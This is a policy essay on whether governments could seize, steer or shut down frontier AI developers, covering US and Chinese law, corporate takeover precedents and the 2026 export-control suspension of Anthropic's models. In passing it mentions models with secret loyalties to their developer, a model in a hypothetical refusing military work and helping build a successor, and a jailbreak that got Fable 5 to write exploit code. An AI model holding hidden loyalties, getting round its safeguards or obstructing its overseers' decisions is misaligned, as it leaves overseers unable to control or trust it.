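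Ordinary dependence also builds up in plain sight, through contracts, security approvals and software that officials use every day, so a government has time to notice and respond. The Pentagon still noticed late. It had already let one company become its only classified supplier when a question from that company alerted it. It would be even less likely to notice a secret loyalty, or a model that a developer used internally and never announced.

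### A large and lasting lead

The argument from dependence therefore rests on the assumption that a single firm gets far ahead of its rivals and stays there. If the lead is large but brief, the state can wait a few months for another firm to catch up. If it is small but lasting, the state can use the second-best model and accept somewhat worse results.

Forethought gives several reasons why a lead might grow and last. Training costs are rising so fast that few organisations may be able to keep up. The first company to automate AI research could pull away from the others, then buy more chips, lobby for rules that hold back competitors, or sabotage them. Governments might also create a lasting lead by merging the leading projects into one. These mechanisms are plausible, but leads have so far been short-lived. Michael told reporters in September that the leader changes every month, "maybe every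 week", and Cotra herself puts the top three companies within months of each other.

If no firm gets such a lead, a state can act against one developer and rely on the others, though it would still have the ordinary dependence that Farrell describes. This dependence weakens the claim that a state can seize a developer at will, even though the developer is still within reach, because the state would first have to spend months moving its own work elsewhere. The company would notice and could use the time to prepare.

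If one firm does get a large and lasting lead, much depends on whether the state wants to deny the firm its AI or capture it. Denial would disable the state's own defences. Capture would become more attractive, since the state would keep the AI it relied on without depending on the company's goodwill. A takeover could work if the staff cooperated and the model obeyed its new owner, so secret loyalties in the model could defeat it. Here too the state would do best to act early, before the lead appeared.

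Cotra would rather prevent one company from getting that much power. Keeping several companies about equally capable would help, but she notes that a tighter race leaves them less time to make their models safe. She is more interested in requiring developers to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outsider would have to check that the company complied with either rule.

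China's position depends on the same assumption. The party-state can choose among several capable developers, some of which, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish the weights of major models. An army that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep using it whatever happens to the company that made it. The army would become dependent on a developer only if that developer kept a much better model private. Beijing has more chances than most governments to find out about such a model, because it imposes controls on AI staff and investigates AI companies.

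## The view that seizure would ruin what the state wants

Even if a state seized a developer's machines, files and keys, they might be of little use to it. On this view, a leading AI developer is valuable because it keeps producing better models, and the force needed to take it over would stop it from doing so.

The most detailed version of this view is a thought experiment by jhallard, a former lab employee. It begins with the real dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026, and everything after that is invented. On the law, jhallard simply assumes that a government that wants something badly enough will find a legal way to get it, then asks what the government would lose by doing so.

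### From a contract dispute to a state-run company

At the start of the story, the government wants to keep using a model it already has, but without the contract's restrictions. The company refuses, so the government uses its powers over defence contracts to impose its own terms. The company loses little and keeps its business customers. But within three months competitors are selling better models, and within a year a capable hobbyist may be able to run something better at home.

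The government therefore demands the newest model and gets it. The model refuses some military and surveillance work, so the government orders a version with the same intelligence and no refusals. Anthropic objects that no such product exists, and that officials cannot even specify one because nobody fully understands how training a model to behave well affects its intelligence. After a legal fight, the company gives in and retrains the model, which is the government's third win in a row.

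At first the damage would be hard to see. Staff would work fewer late nights, communicate more formally and write memos to protect themselves, and retraining the model would take twice as long as it should. Three or four important people would leave within a month, probably beginning with senior researchers in alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. Managers would have to reorganise teams to cover for them, which would delay projects unrelated to the government.

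The company then runs short of money. jhallard describes companies that investors value at 25 times their revenue, that are far from making a profit, and that have promised to buy billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Once investors believe the government might take the technology, they pay less for shares, and the company struggles to meet those promises. The government has not yet taken any chips, but it can't let the company fail, because the losses would spread to its cloud suppliers. It therefore guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats, regular reports and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff. Employees who came for the money leave as their shares lose value, customers leave too, and the company loses the usage data that would have improved its next model. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen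 behind.

Each step is plausible, but the argument needs all of them, and events have cast doubt on the step about investors leaving. In reality, the government blacklisted Anthropic and threatened its suppliers. Yet by June, according to Fortune (2026), the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. A public fight with the executive branch evidently did not drive investors away. But the government neither forced the company to retrain a model nor demanded seats on its board, and investors might have reacted differently if it had done either.

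The idea that delay is expensive has better support. Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, pointed out that developers earn back a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A takeover that delayed one release by three months could therefore cost the developer much of the money for its next model, even if nobody resigned.

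The state could also take over a bankrupt AI developer without meeting resistance. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposes that if the two companies fail financially, Washington should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. Investors would already have lost their money, and employees would have less reason to blame the government. Schneier's goal also differs from that of jhallard's Pentagon, since a laboratory that serves the public interest could be worth having even if it no longer built the best model in the world.

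### What an order can move

A government can send chips, gas turbines or a working data centre to a more cooperative company. It can also order a developer to hand over its weights, datasets and training code. But the staff's unwritten know-how, which jhallard calls tacit knowledge, "by definition, can't be seized and transferred".

On this account, so much of the knowledge is unwritten because nobody has a reliable method for making a leading model. Researchers choose some of the settings for a training run by guesswork. Sometimes an experiment works very well and no one can explain why, or an ordinary-looking run disappoints and the team has to look for the fault. Early decisions about a model's design also affect which hardware a company buys and which skills its staff develop, which limits what the company can try a year later. An official with the complete files could see what the company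 did last time, but would get much less help in deciding what to do next.

Two American companies show that money and chips are not enough to make a developer a leader in AI. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 it still had not rejoined the leaders. Leicht adds in *The Moonshot* that Meta's superintelligence lab is still caught up in internal quarrels, and that Elon Musk's xAI now rents out computing power to Anthropic. Neither case is quite the same as a seizure. Meta had to build a team from other companies' researchers, whereas a state that took over a developer would start with a team that already worked well together, but would have to persuade it to stay and make an effort. State takeovers in other industries are a closer test of whether it could.

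jhallard doubts that it could, partly because many of the most important researchers are already rich. A government can't easily hold them with a pay rise, and in California they can walk into a competitor's office the next day. Visas give it more leverage, since many AI researchers in the United States are foreign. Officials could speed up renewals for people at approved companies and slow them down for everyone else. But jhallard thinks that threatening researchers' right to work could do more damage than seizing machines.

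A government might not notice the damage for some time. It can count benchmark scores, audits and compliance forms, but it would struggle to tell which company is likely to lead in six months. Companies that want its money would learn to produce whatever it counts. The R Street Institute, which campaigns against state control and so could be expected to agree, argues similarly in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that officials tend to preserve existing structures, while several of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago.

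All of this concerns the next model. The weights the state has already captured will run as well in a year as they do today, even if the staff leave, but they will lose their advantage over other models. jhallard accepts that this loss hardly matters for some military purposes, because armed forces often prefer a reliable system to the newest one. But it matters a great deal in cyberwarfare, where a small advantage can grow quickly.

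The size of the loss depends on how close the competitors are. jhallard put the lead of American labs over Chinese ones at about seven months in early 2026. Suppose a takeover halves the speed of a company with that lead. A Chinese competitor working at its usual pace would gain half a month every month and draw level after fourteen months. An American competitor one month behind would catch up in two. A government that took over one of several closely matched companies would soon lose the lead, although the country might keep its lead through the companies left alone.

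### Why Beijing might prefer to steer

Beijing could take over an AI company or compel its cooperation more easily than Washington could, but a lab working under orders may not do its best work. The Cairo Review calls this a paradox of control. China's leading labs rely on elite engineers, open research networks, commercial customers and enough freedom to try new designs. A lab that answered mainly to officials could fall behind even with privileged access to the state's computers.

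Chinese policy documents give some support to this view. They call for better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and wider access to computing power, which suggests that officials know they need willing researchers. A 2026 panel described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *How China Builds AI Power* also started from the premise that China's AI industry runs on competition among firms, localities and labs rather than central planning.

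Beijing can influence these companies in many ways without owning them. Every generative AI service open to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025, according to Lawfare. The state also buys AI services, sets standards and builds computing centres that private firms depend on. The Cairo Review compares the result to an exoskeleton that directs the industry's movements while the companies inside remain formally independent.

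Steering can do harm too. When Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing discouraged its own labs from buying them, although they were better than domestic chips, because it wanted to push demand towards Chinese manufacturers. Lawfare takes this as a sign that China is not in an all-out race to build human-level AI. It also weakens the argument that fear of slowing a lab down would keep Beijing from taking it over, since Beijing has already accepted slower progress for more control over its chip supply. The Cairo Review itself sees gradual over-steering as China's main risk, because it could drive away talent and discourage experiment.

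The article lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

1. A lab or model becomes strategically indispensable while resisting state guidance, especially on military, security or social-governance uses.
2. A model contributes to a major safety or political incident, such as a serious cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, large-scale unrest or the spread of politically sensitive information.
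3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power and capable models.
4. American or allied labs cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
5. Beijing loses control over computing power because leading labs use offshore clusters, foreign cloud services or foreign capital in ways it finds unacceptable.

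The Cairo Review calls the fourth condition perhaps the most important. Unusually, it does not require the Chinese companies to do anything wrong. It would also arise when Beijing was behind, so fear would push it towards a takeover just when losing its best researchers would do the most harm. Even then, the article expects formal nationalisation only if milder measures failed and one firm became both central and unmanageable.

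It gives a similar list for the United States: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on leading models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A breakthrough in either country could therefore make the other's government more likely to take over its own labs.

### Fewer people to lose

The case against seizure depends heavily on researchers who can leave, and jhallard admits that developers are working hard to need fewer of them. A lab with 200 irreplaceable researchers falls apart under government pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research looks more like a defence contractor, which governments have long experience of handling. Governments can replace executives, threaten them with personal liability or put their own people on the board. jhallard credits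 this objection to Herbie Bradley on Twitter and concedes that the rest of the essay is in tension with it.

Ordinary engineering is already heavily automated. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

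The company also reports that its agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

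AI is worse at deciding what to do. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A state could not yet rely on these systems to replace the people with the best judgement.

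Later evidence from 2026 is similarly mixed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but people still set the priorities and judge the results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that how much work OpenAI gives to agents does not show how many researchers they could replace. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI's agents were completing, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failing 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference.

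The hardest test for AI agents was to invent a new training technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI that asked agents to find one as good as a technique in a recent paper they had never seen. The agents' best attempts produced 15 per cent of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

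A state that took over a leading developer today could probably withstand the loss of more programmers than it could have in 2024. But each person who chooses the experiments now directs far more work than before, so each of their resignations may do more damage. jhallard thinks the last 50 people left at a developer might keep their leverage indefinitely, or might become replaceable sooner than anyone expects.

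The state would also have to seize the replacements. Claude can do Anthropic's programming only while it has working machines and readable weights. If a raid yielded only encrypted files, the state would lose the AI workforce along with the human one. And if the model had learned to refuse certain military work, as in jhallard's story, it might refuse to help build a successor that would do that work.

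In one of the essay's four possible endings, perhaps the most likely in the long run, the government waits. As research becomes more automated, power inside the companies moves to a few executives, and the state can eventually take control without setting off mass resignations. jhallard calls this "nationalization by patience". Waiting is risky because a company that automates its research may also pull far ahead of its rivals, and could by then have the secretly loyal models that Forethought's researchers worry about. The state would have to wait until the company needed few people but act before those few could resist it. Nobody knows whether such a moment will come, or whether officials would recognise it.

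Beijing would also have less to lose by taking over a Chinese lab if automation let the lab keep improving its models without most of its engineers. However, the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI describe American companies, and Chinese labs with less computing power may automate their research more slowly.

### When ruin is acceptable

A state that only wants to stop a developer from using its AI does not need to keep the researchers happy. It does not need the company to be able to build another model, and may prefer that the company can't. jhallard says that hostile regulation is generally destructive, good at crippling an uncooperative company but poor at making a cooperative one more capable. That weakness does not matter to a state that only wants to stop the developer.

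Denial can also take very little effort. Saunders recounts in *AIPolitics 21* that in June 2026 a single letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer within hours. The government did not have to keep anyone at work or understand how the models had been trained.

But ruining a company does not destroy what its employees know. In another of jhallard's endings, researchers and investors leave for offshore labs or open-source projects, and the country loses its lead. A government that broke up a developer because it feared the technology could spread the same expertise to several places, some of them abroad. China's travel restrictions would help its government prevent this, whereas the US government would find it hard even to stop researchers from joining another American lab.

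The financial damage would spread to other developers. A government that feared one company but relied on its competitors would make it harder for them to raise money. One that wanted every developer to stop might welcome that, but it would still have to deal with losses at the cloud companies, whose spending on AI has been holding up American economic growth.

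## What Chinese law and practice allow

Chinese law would do little to stop officials who were willing to accept those losses. Police and intelligence officers can enter a data centre and demand files even when there is no emergency. Governments can requisition the machines, but only in an emergency or after a mobilisation order. The statutes are much less useful for getting a locked model to run or keeping its makers at work. None of the main statutes sets out how the state could take over and manage an AI company.

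### The powers on paper

Five laws matter most. Article numbers for the Cybersecurity Law are the original ones, which legislators shifted when they amended it in 2025.

| Law | Power | Trigger | Who decides | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Defence Mobilisation Law (revised 2026) | Art. 63: take civilian facilities, equipment and premises | Mobilisation, if state reserves fall short | The legislature's Standing Committee orders mobilisation; governments from county level up take the property | "Fair and reasonable" |
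| Emergency Response Law (revised 2024) | Art. 12: requisition equipment, facilities, premises and vehicles | Urgent need in a disaster, accident, epidemic or public-security incident | Governments from county level up, and their departments | Yes, and the property goes back afterwards |
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Arts. 14, 16 and 17: demand help, enter restricted places, take files, requisition premises | Intelligence work | State security, police and military intelligence bodies | Yes, for losses |
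| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | Art. 28: demand technical support; Art. 58: restrict communications in an area | Art. 28: national security or a criminal case; Art. 58: a major public-security incident | Art. 28: police and state security; Art. 58: the State Council, China's cabinet | None stated |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Art. 35: obtain data | National security or a criminal case | Police and state security, after internal approval | None stated |

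These powers overlap, so officials can often choose the law whose conditions are easiest to meet. None of the five requires them to seek a judge's approval first.

### Requisitioning the machines

The mobilisation law is the broadest of these laws, and its revised version has applied since 1 October 2026. 党建网, a website run under the Party's propaganda department, carries the official text in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). Article 13 lets the Standing Committee order full or partial mobilisation when something threatens China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests". If the threat is direct and urgent, Article 14 lets the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, act immediately and report to the Standing Committee at the same time.

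The 2010 law did not list "development interests" among its grounds for mobilisation. Kwiatkowski notes in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia* that nobody has defined the phrase, and he thinks it is vague enough to cover sanctions or export controls. A tighter American embargo on chips might therefore be enough to trigger mobilisation. Yang Tai-yuan, a Taiwanese security consultant quoted in Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*, calls the law "a blank check". The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, replied that such critics make a living from hyping a China threat. The critics have the stronger argument about what can trigger mobilisation, because the legislature has never defied the Party leadership on a matter of this kind.

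The *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026), published in April, would let officials take civilian resources, which it defines as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organisations or individuals own or use. This definition easily covers accelerators and the buildings that house them. The words "or use" would also cover machines that a developer rents from a cloud company. Model weights fit the definition poorly, because the Chinese term for materials, *wuzi*, ordinarily means physical goods.

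Under the draft, a military unit that wanted a data centre would have to apply to the local government, which would take the property, register it and give the owner a receipt. If a company refused, the government would set a deadline, after which it could use compulsion and impose a fine. In November, officials in Nanjing explained the final rules to local managers and militia commanders, as 薛 (2026) reported in *国防动员人人有责*. Household necessities and the essentials of care homes are exempt. Other property goes back to its owner after use, with compensation if it is damaged or lost.

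That describes requisition, which is temporary. The final law adds expropriation, which Kwiatkowski explains lets the state keep what it takes. He also notes that legislators dropped a sentence requiring the state to pay for converting civilian property to military use. The promised "fair and reasonable" compensation may also be worth little to an AI company. The National Defence Law provides for compensation for "direct economic losses", according to China Daily's English text, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020). A developer could claim for a damaged server, but probably not for customers who left while the army was using it.

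Chinese military commentators want mobilisation to cover AI. In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026), Xu Kui, a professor at the National Defence University, said that the "emerging fields" in Article 8 include AI. Li Weihai of the China University of Political Science and Law added that mobilisation now extends to data and to the dispatch of computing power. A government that can dispatch computing power can decide whose work a data centre runs first without seizing its hardware.

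Article 49 comes closest to covering the model itself. Once mobilisation begins, companies that supply technology, data or software for military production must put that work first. Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, concludes from the similar wording of the April draft that Chinese law treats a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a "mobilizable asset". That is a fair account of the policy, but the article requires companies to serve the army first as a customer and does not expressly give officials a copy of the weights. Datenna, in *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), interprets Article 7 as a wider power to collect defence-related data from any Chinese entity. Datenna sells background checks on Chinese companies, so it has some interest in alarming readers. Article 7 itself only has the state collect such data "in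 accordance with law", so officials would need a second statute to rely on.

The law also helps officials find out in peacetime what they could later take. Article 26 sets up a survey of mobilisation potential, which the organisations it covers must answer truthfully. A developer might have to list its accelerators years before the state wanted to use them. Officials seem to need this help. Domino Theory reports an estimate by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology that the drone industry could meet only 60 per cent of wartime needs, mainly because civilian firms are difficult to mobilise, even though China has about 70 per cent of world production capacity.

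Chinese law also lets the state call on a developer's staff. After mobilisation, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 owe defence service, with exemptions for illness, pregnancy and some essential jobs, according to CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law*. The April draft waived the age limits for people with special technical skills. Article 37 of the final law bars reservists earmarked for call-up from leaving the place where they are registered without permission. Xu says the reserve pool now includes technical specialists from industry, so an engineer registered as a reservist in Hangzhou could need permission to leave.

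Without a mobilisation, officials could use the Emergency Response Law. The National Health Commission's translation, *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), shows that the 2007 version let governments take property in an emergency if they returned it and paid compensation. The version in force since November 2024 keeps that rule. A major AI-enabled cyberattack could plausibly count as an emergency, and a city might then take accelerators temporarily to fight it, though keeping them would be much harder to justify.

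Low-level officials have used emergency powers freely. In February 2020 the health bureau of Dali, a city in Yunnan, took only hours to requisition several hundred boxes of face masks that were passing through on their way to Chongqing. The provincial authorities, rather than a court, made Dali return the masks, and they disciplined the officials responsible. A county that seized a leading developer's machines without Beijing's approval could expect similar treatment.

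### Obtaining weights and keys

Ordinary security laws are more useful than emergency laws for obtaining files such as model weights. The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which plainly includes a weight file. Article 35 allows police and state security bodies to obtain data to protect national security or investigate a crime, and requires whoever holds it to cooperate. These bodies must follow a strict approval procedure, but it is internal to the state. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (at most about US$70,000), which is a small sum for DeepSeek.

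The National Intelligence Law puts individuals at more risk. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work and keep its secrets. With approval and identification, officers may enter restricted places, question people and take files or objects. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the offence is serious. The powers are for intelligence work, so they would support copying a model for the security services but not running the company that made it.

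Chinese police can also treat the developer as a suspect. They issue their own search warrants and may seize anything that could be evidence. They must leave items unrelated to the case, but a company under investigation would struggle to dispute which disks are unrelated.

The statutes cover encryption keys in less detail. Article 28 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give police and state security bodies "technical support and assistance", and officers would surely read that to include unlocking a server. The Counterterrorism Law of 2015 mentions decryption explicitly, but only for terrorism cases. An engineer who refused to unlock a server would have very little legal protection. If she had already destroyed the only key, the state could punish her but would still not have the model.

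The most likely lawful way for the state to capture a Chinese model is therefore through a secret data demand. Officers would require the company to copy the weights and explain how to run them, and the secrecy rules would bar everyone involved from talking about it. The service would stay online, so the state would capture the model without denying the company its use.

### Cutting a company off

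Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law allows temporary limits on network communications, but only in a particular area and with the State Council's approval. Authorities had imposed such limits before the law existed, cutting most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after riots there in July 2009.

Mobilisation gives the central government wider control. The April draft let the State Council and the Central Military Commission put telecommunications, information networks and energy supply under special control, and restrict the movement of people and goods. According to Datenna, the final law adds that such measures must be necessary, reasonable and timely. Officials would not need mobilisation powers to stop a single developer. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, can order a product off the market. That would end the public service, but the company could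 keep training models in private, so the order would achieve only part of what denial requires.

The AI article that legislators added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 commits the state to supporting AI research, algorithms and the building of computing power, as Jiang Chenglong (2025) reported in *China revises Cybersecurity Law to bolster AI development*. It does not create a new power to seize anything.

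### What the Private Economy Promotion Law protects

A Chinese developer objecting to a seizure would probably cite the Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025. Article 61 requires officials who expropriate or requisition property to keep strictly to their legal powers and procedures and to pay fair and reasonable compensation. Article 62 forbids them to seal, seize or freeze more property than a case justifies, or to hold it for longer than the rules permit. Investigators must also try not to disrupt normal business.

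These rules address what Chinese businesspeople call "deep-sea fishing". Police from poor localities had been travelling to richer provinces to detain entrepreneurs and freeze their accounts, apparently to raise money. A developer could use the law against a distant county police force, and central officials might well take the developer's side.

It offers little protection against the central government. Its main test is whether officials followed the law, and the laws in the table give them wide powers. It creates no independent body to hear complaints. Chinese courts answer to the Party, and the Administrative Litigation Law bars them from hearing suits over acts of state in national defence, which would probably rule out a challenge to a mobilisation order. The company might win more compensation for its servers, but it would be unlikely to prevent their seizure.

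The law may matter more in politics than in court. Beijing passed it to reassure entrepreneurs after several years of crackdowns, and seizing a famous AI company would largely defeat that purpose. China's leaders can still decide to accept that damage, and no judge can overrule them.

### Anbang, Tomorrow Holding and Ant

The party-state's treatment of large private firms is a better guide to its behaviour than the statutes are. Its most complete takeover was of Anbang, an insurer with nearly 2 trillion yuan in assets. On 23 February 2018 the insurance regulator announced that it was taking control for a year under Article 144 of the Insurance Law, which allows a takeover when a company's conduct seriously endangers its ability to pay claims. Officials from the regulator, the central bank and other financial agencies assumed the powers of the board and managers the same day. An industry rescue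 fund put in about 61 billion yuan. A Shanghai court sentenced the chairman, Wu Xiaohui, to 18 years in prison for fraud and embezzlement. The regulator extended the takeover by a year and ended it in February 2020. By then a new company, Dajia, held the sound parts of the business, and the rescue fund was its main owner.

In a wider takeover on 17 July 2020, regulators took control of nine institutions tied to Tomorrow Holding, the financial group of the billionaire Xiao Jianhua: four insurers, two trust companies, two securities brokers and a futures broker. They used the takeover powers in the laws for each type of firm, and said that several had hidden who controlled them. Government teams took charge and hired established competitors, such as CITIC Trust and New China Life, to handle the daily business. Regulators later extended the takeover by a year. After that, the carmaker BYD bought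 one of the insurers, a state-owned group took over one of the brokers, and one of the trust companies went bankrupt. In August 2022 a court sentenced Xiao to 13 years in prison and fined his group 55 billion yuan.

In both cases the state took custody of the man long before it took control of the business, which gave it plenty of time to learn how the business worked. Police detained Wu in June 2017, eight months before regulators entered Anbang. Xiao disappeared from a Hong Kong hotel in January 2017, three and a half years before regulators took over his companies.

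The Chinese state changed Ant Group's business, supervision and controlling shareholder without replacing its managers or taking its servers. Jack Ma, who founded the payments and lending company, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai on 24 October 2020. Four agencies summoned him and two executives on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which was to raise at least US$34 billion, citing its listing rules and a change in the regulatory environment. Ant then agreed to restructure itself as a financial holding company under the central bank. In January 2023 Ma gave up control, cutting his voting rights from more than half to about 6 per cent. That July, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.1 billion yuan and said most of the problems had been corrected.

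### Why an insurer is easier to take over

Anbang's most important assets were financial claims, such as bank deposits, bonds and shares. These are entries in ledgers kept by Chinese banks and central depositories, which the state supervises. Once the regulator changes who may sign for the company, the old managers can no longer move the money. An owner can't encrypt a government bond to make it useless to the state or keep a spare copy abroad, as a developer could with model weights. The company's liabilities are on record too, so a new manager can look up what it owes and to whom.

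No such register exists for model weights. A regulator could replace a developer's legal representative in an afternoon and still not know how many copies of the model existed or who held the keys. A leading AI model also becomes outdated within months and depends on its makers' know-how, whereas a life insurance policy sold in 2017 may still bring in premiums in 2037, and a competent manager from another insurer can administer it.

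Anbang did own one group of assets outside the registers the Chinese state controlled. In 2019 its successor, which the Chinese government had set up to rescue it, agreed to sell 15 American luxury hotels to the South Korean firm Mirae for US$5.8 billion. Mirae backed out during the pandemic, and in November 2020 a Delaware court ruled in Mirae's favour. The successor's link to the Chinese government gave it no special standing there. Beijing would be in a similar position if it tried to seize a developer's machines in a foreign data centre, although model weights, unlike hotels, can be copied.

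The law differs too. Financial statutes say when a regulator may replace a firm's management and what powers the replacements have. The five laws in the table contain nothing similar for an AI developer. Officials could improvise by bringing a criminal case or pressing the founder to hand over his shares. Liang Wenfeng, who controls DeepSeek, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, which gives financial regulators a way to pressure him. But improvising takes time, and the delay would warn the developer.

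Ant is the closest of the three cases to an AI company, since much of its value was in software, data and engineers. It is also the one that the state left under Ant's own management. Financial regulators had reasons for this unrelated to software, including that hundreds of millions of people used Ant's payment app every day. Still, the case is consistent with the view that Beijing prefers to steer technology companies rather than run them.

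### The summons of September 2026

Regulators have begun with a summons for AI developers too. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese labs of relaying customers' requests through Claude and harvesting the answers, in roughly 190 million exchanges. Stan, citing The Information, reports that the Cyberspace Administration summoned all seven, then focused on possible leaks of user data at DeepSeek and Moonshot, where it has questioned staff.

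Alibaba is not the focus, although its campaign accounted for more than 151 million of the exchanges, against about 23 million for Moonshot and just over 12 million for DeepSeek. The Information's reporter, Jing Yang, attributed this to the examples that Anthropic's report described in detail.

The regulator can summon a company and act against it without going to court. The Data Security Law lets authorities call in a company whose handling of data looks risky and order it to fix the problem. A summons is also an easy way for officials to learn how a developer's systems work and who runs them. Harsher action can follow quickly, as when Ant's share sale was halted a day after its executives met regulators. By 22 September the regulator had not decided on any penalty for DeepSeek or Moonshot, and neither company had commented publicly. If it goes further, it could order either company to withdraw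 a product, which would hurt the business badly but leave the weights where they are.

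## What the United States did in 2026 without seizing anything

The American government has taken an AI product off the market, as China's regulator could do with DeepSeek's or Moonshot's products. In June 2026 the government sent Anthropic a letter, and the company switched off its two best models the same day. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had threatened to use a Cold War production law against Anthropic, and then blacklisted the company. Officials did not enter a building or take a file in either case, partly because they had easier ways to apply pressure and partly because American law would have made a seizure difficult.

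### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

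At 5:21pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

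Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used Fable 5. Many companies had also built the models into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows might stop working, even at companies with only American staff. The law firm called the government's action the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

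Foreign customers had even less protection. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that firms and public bodies in allied countries had no notice of the cut-off and no way to seek redress under their contracts. They conclude that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days.

### The reasons on each side

In his written reason, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Officials gave Anthropic a more specific reason orally, saying they believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

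Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the grounds. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, argued that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic said that recalling models over such narrow faults would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer this way. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter that Sunday.

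Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. But most of the public detail about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the fault.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

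The release had conditions. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes an exchange in which Commerce dropped the licence requirement and Anthropic made a set of security commitments. The broadcaster DW reported that these included looking for security risks and dealing with them proactively. Anthropic published its own list of four:

1. Government testers get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with Anthropic staff to help them.
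2. The company tells officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
3. It sets up teams for joint research and provides computing power for government testing.
4. It works with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

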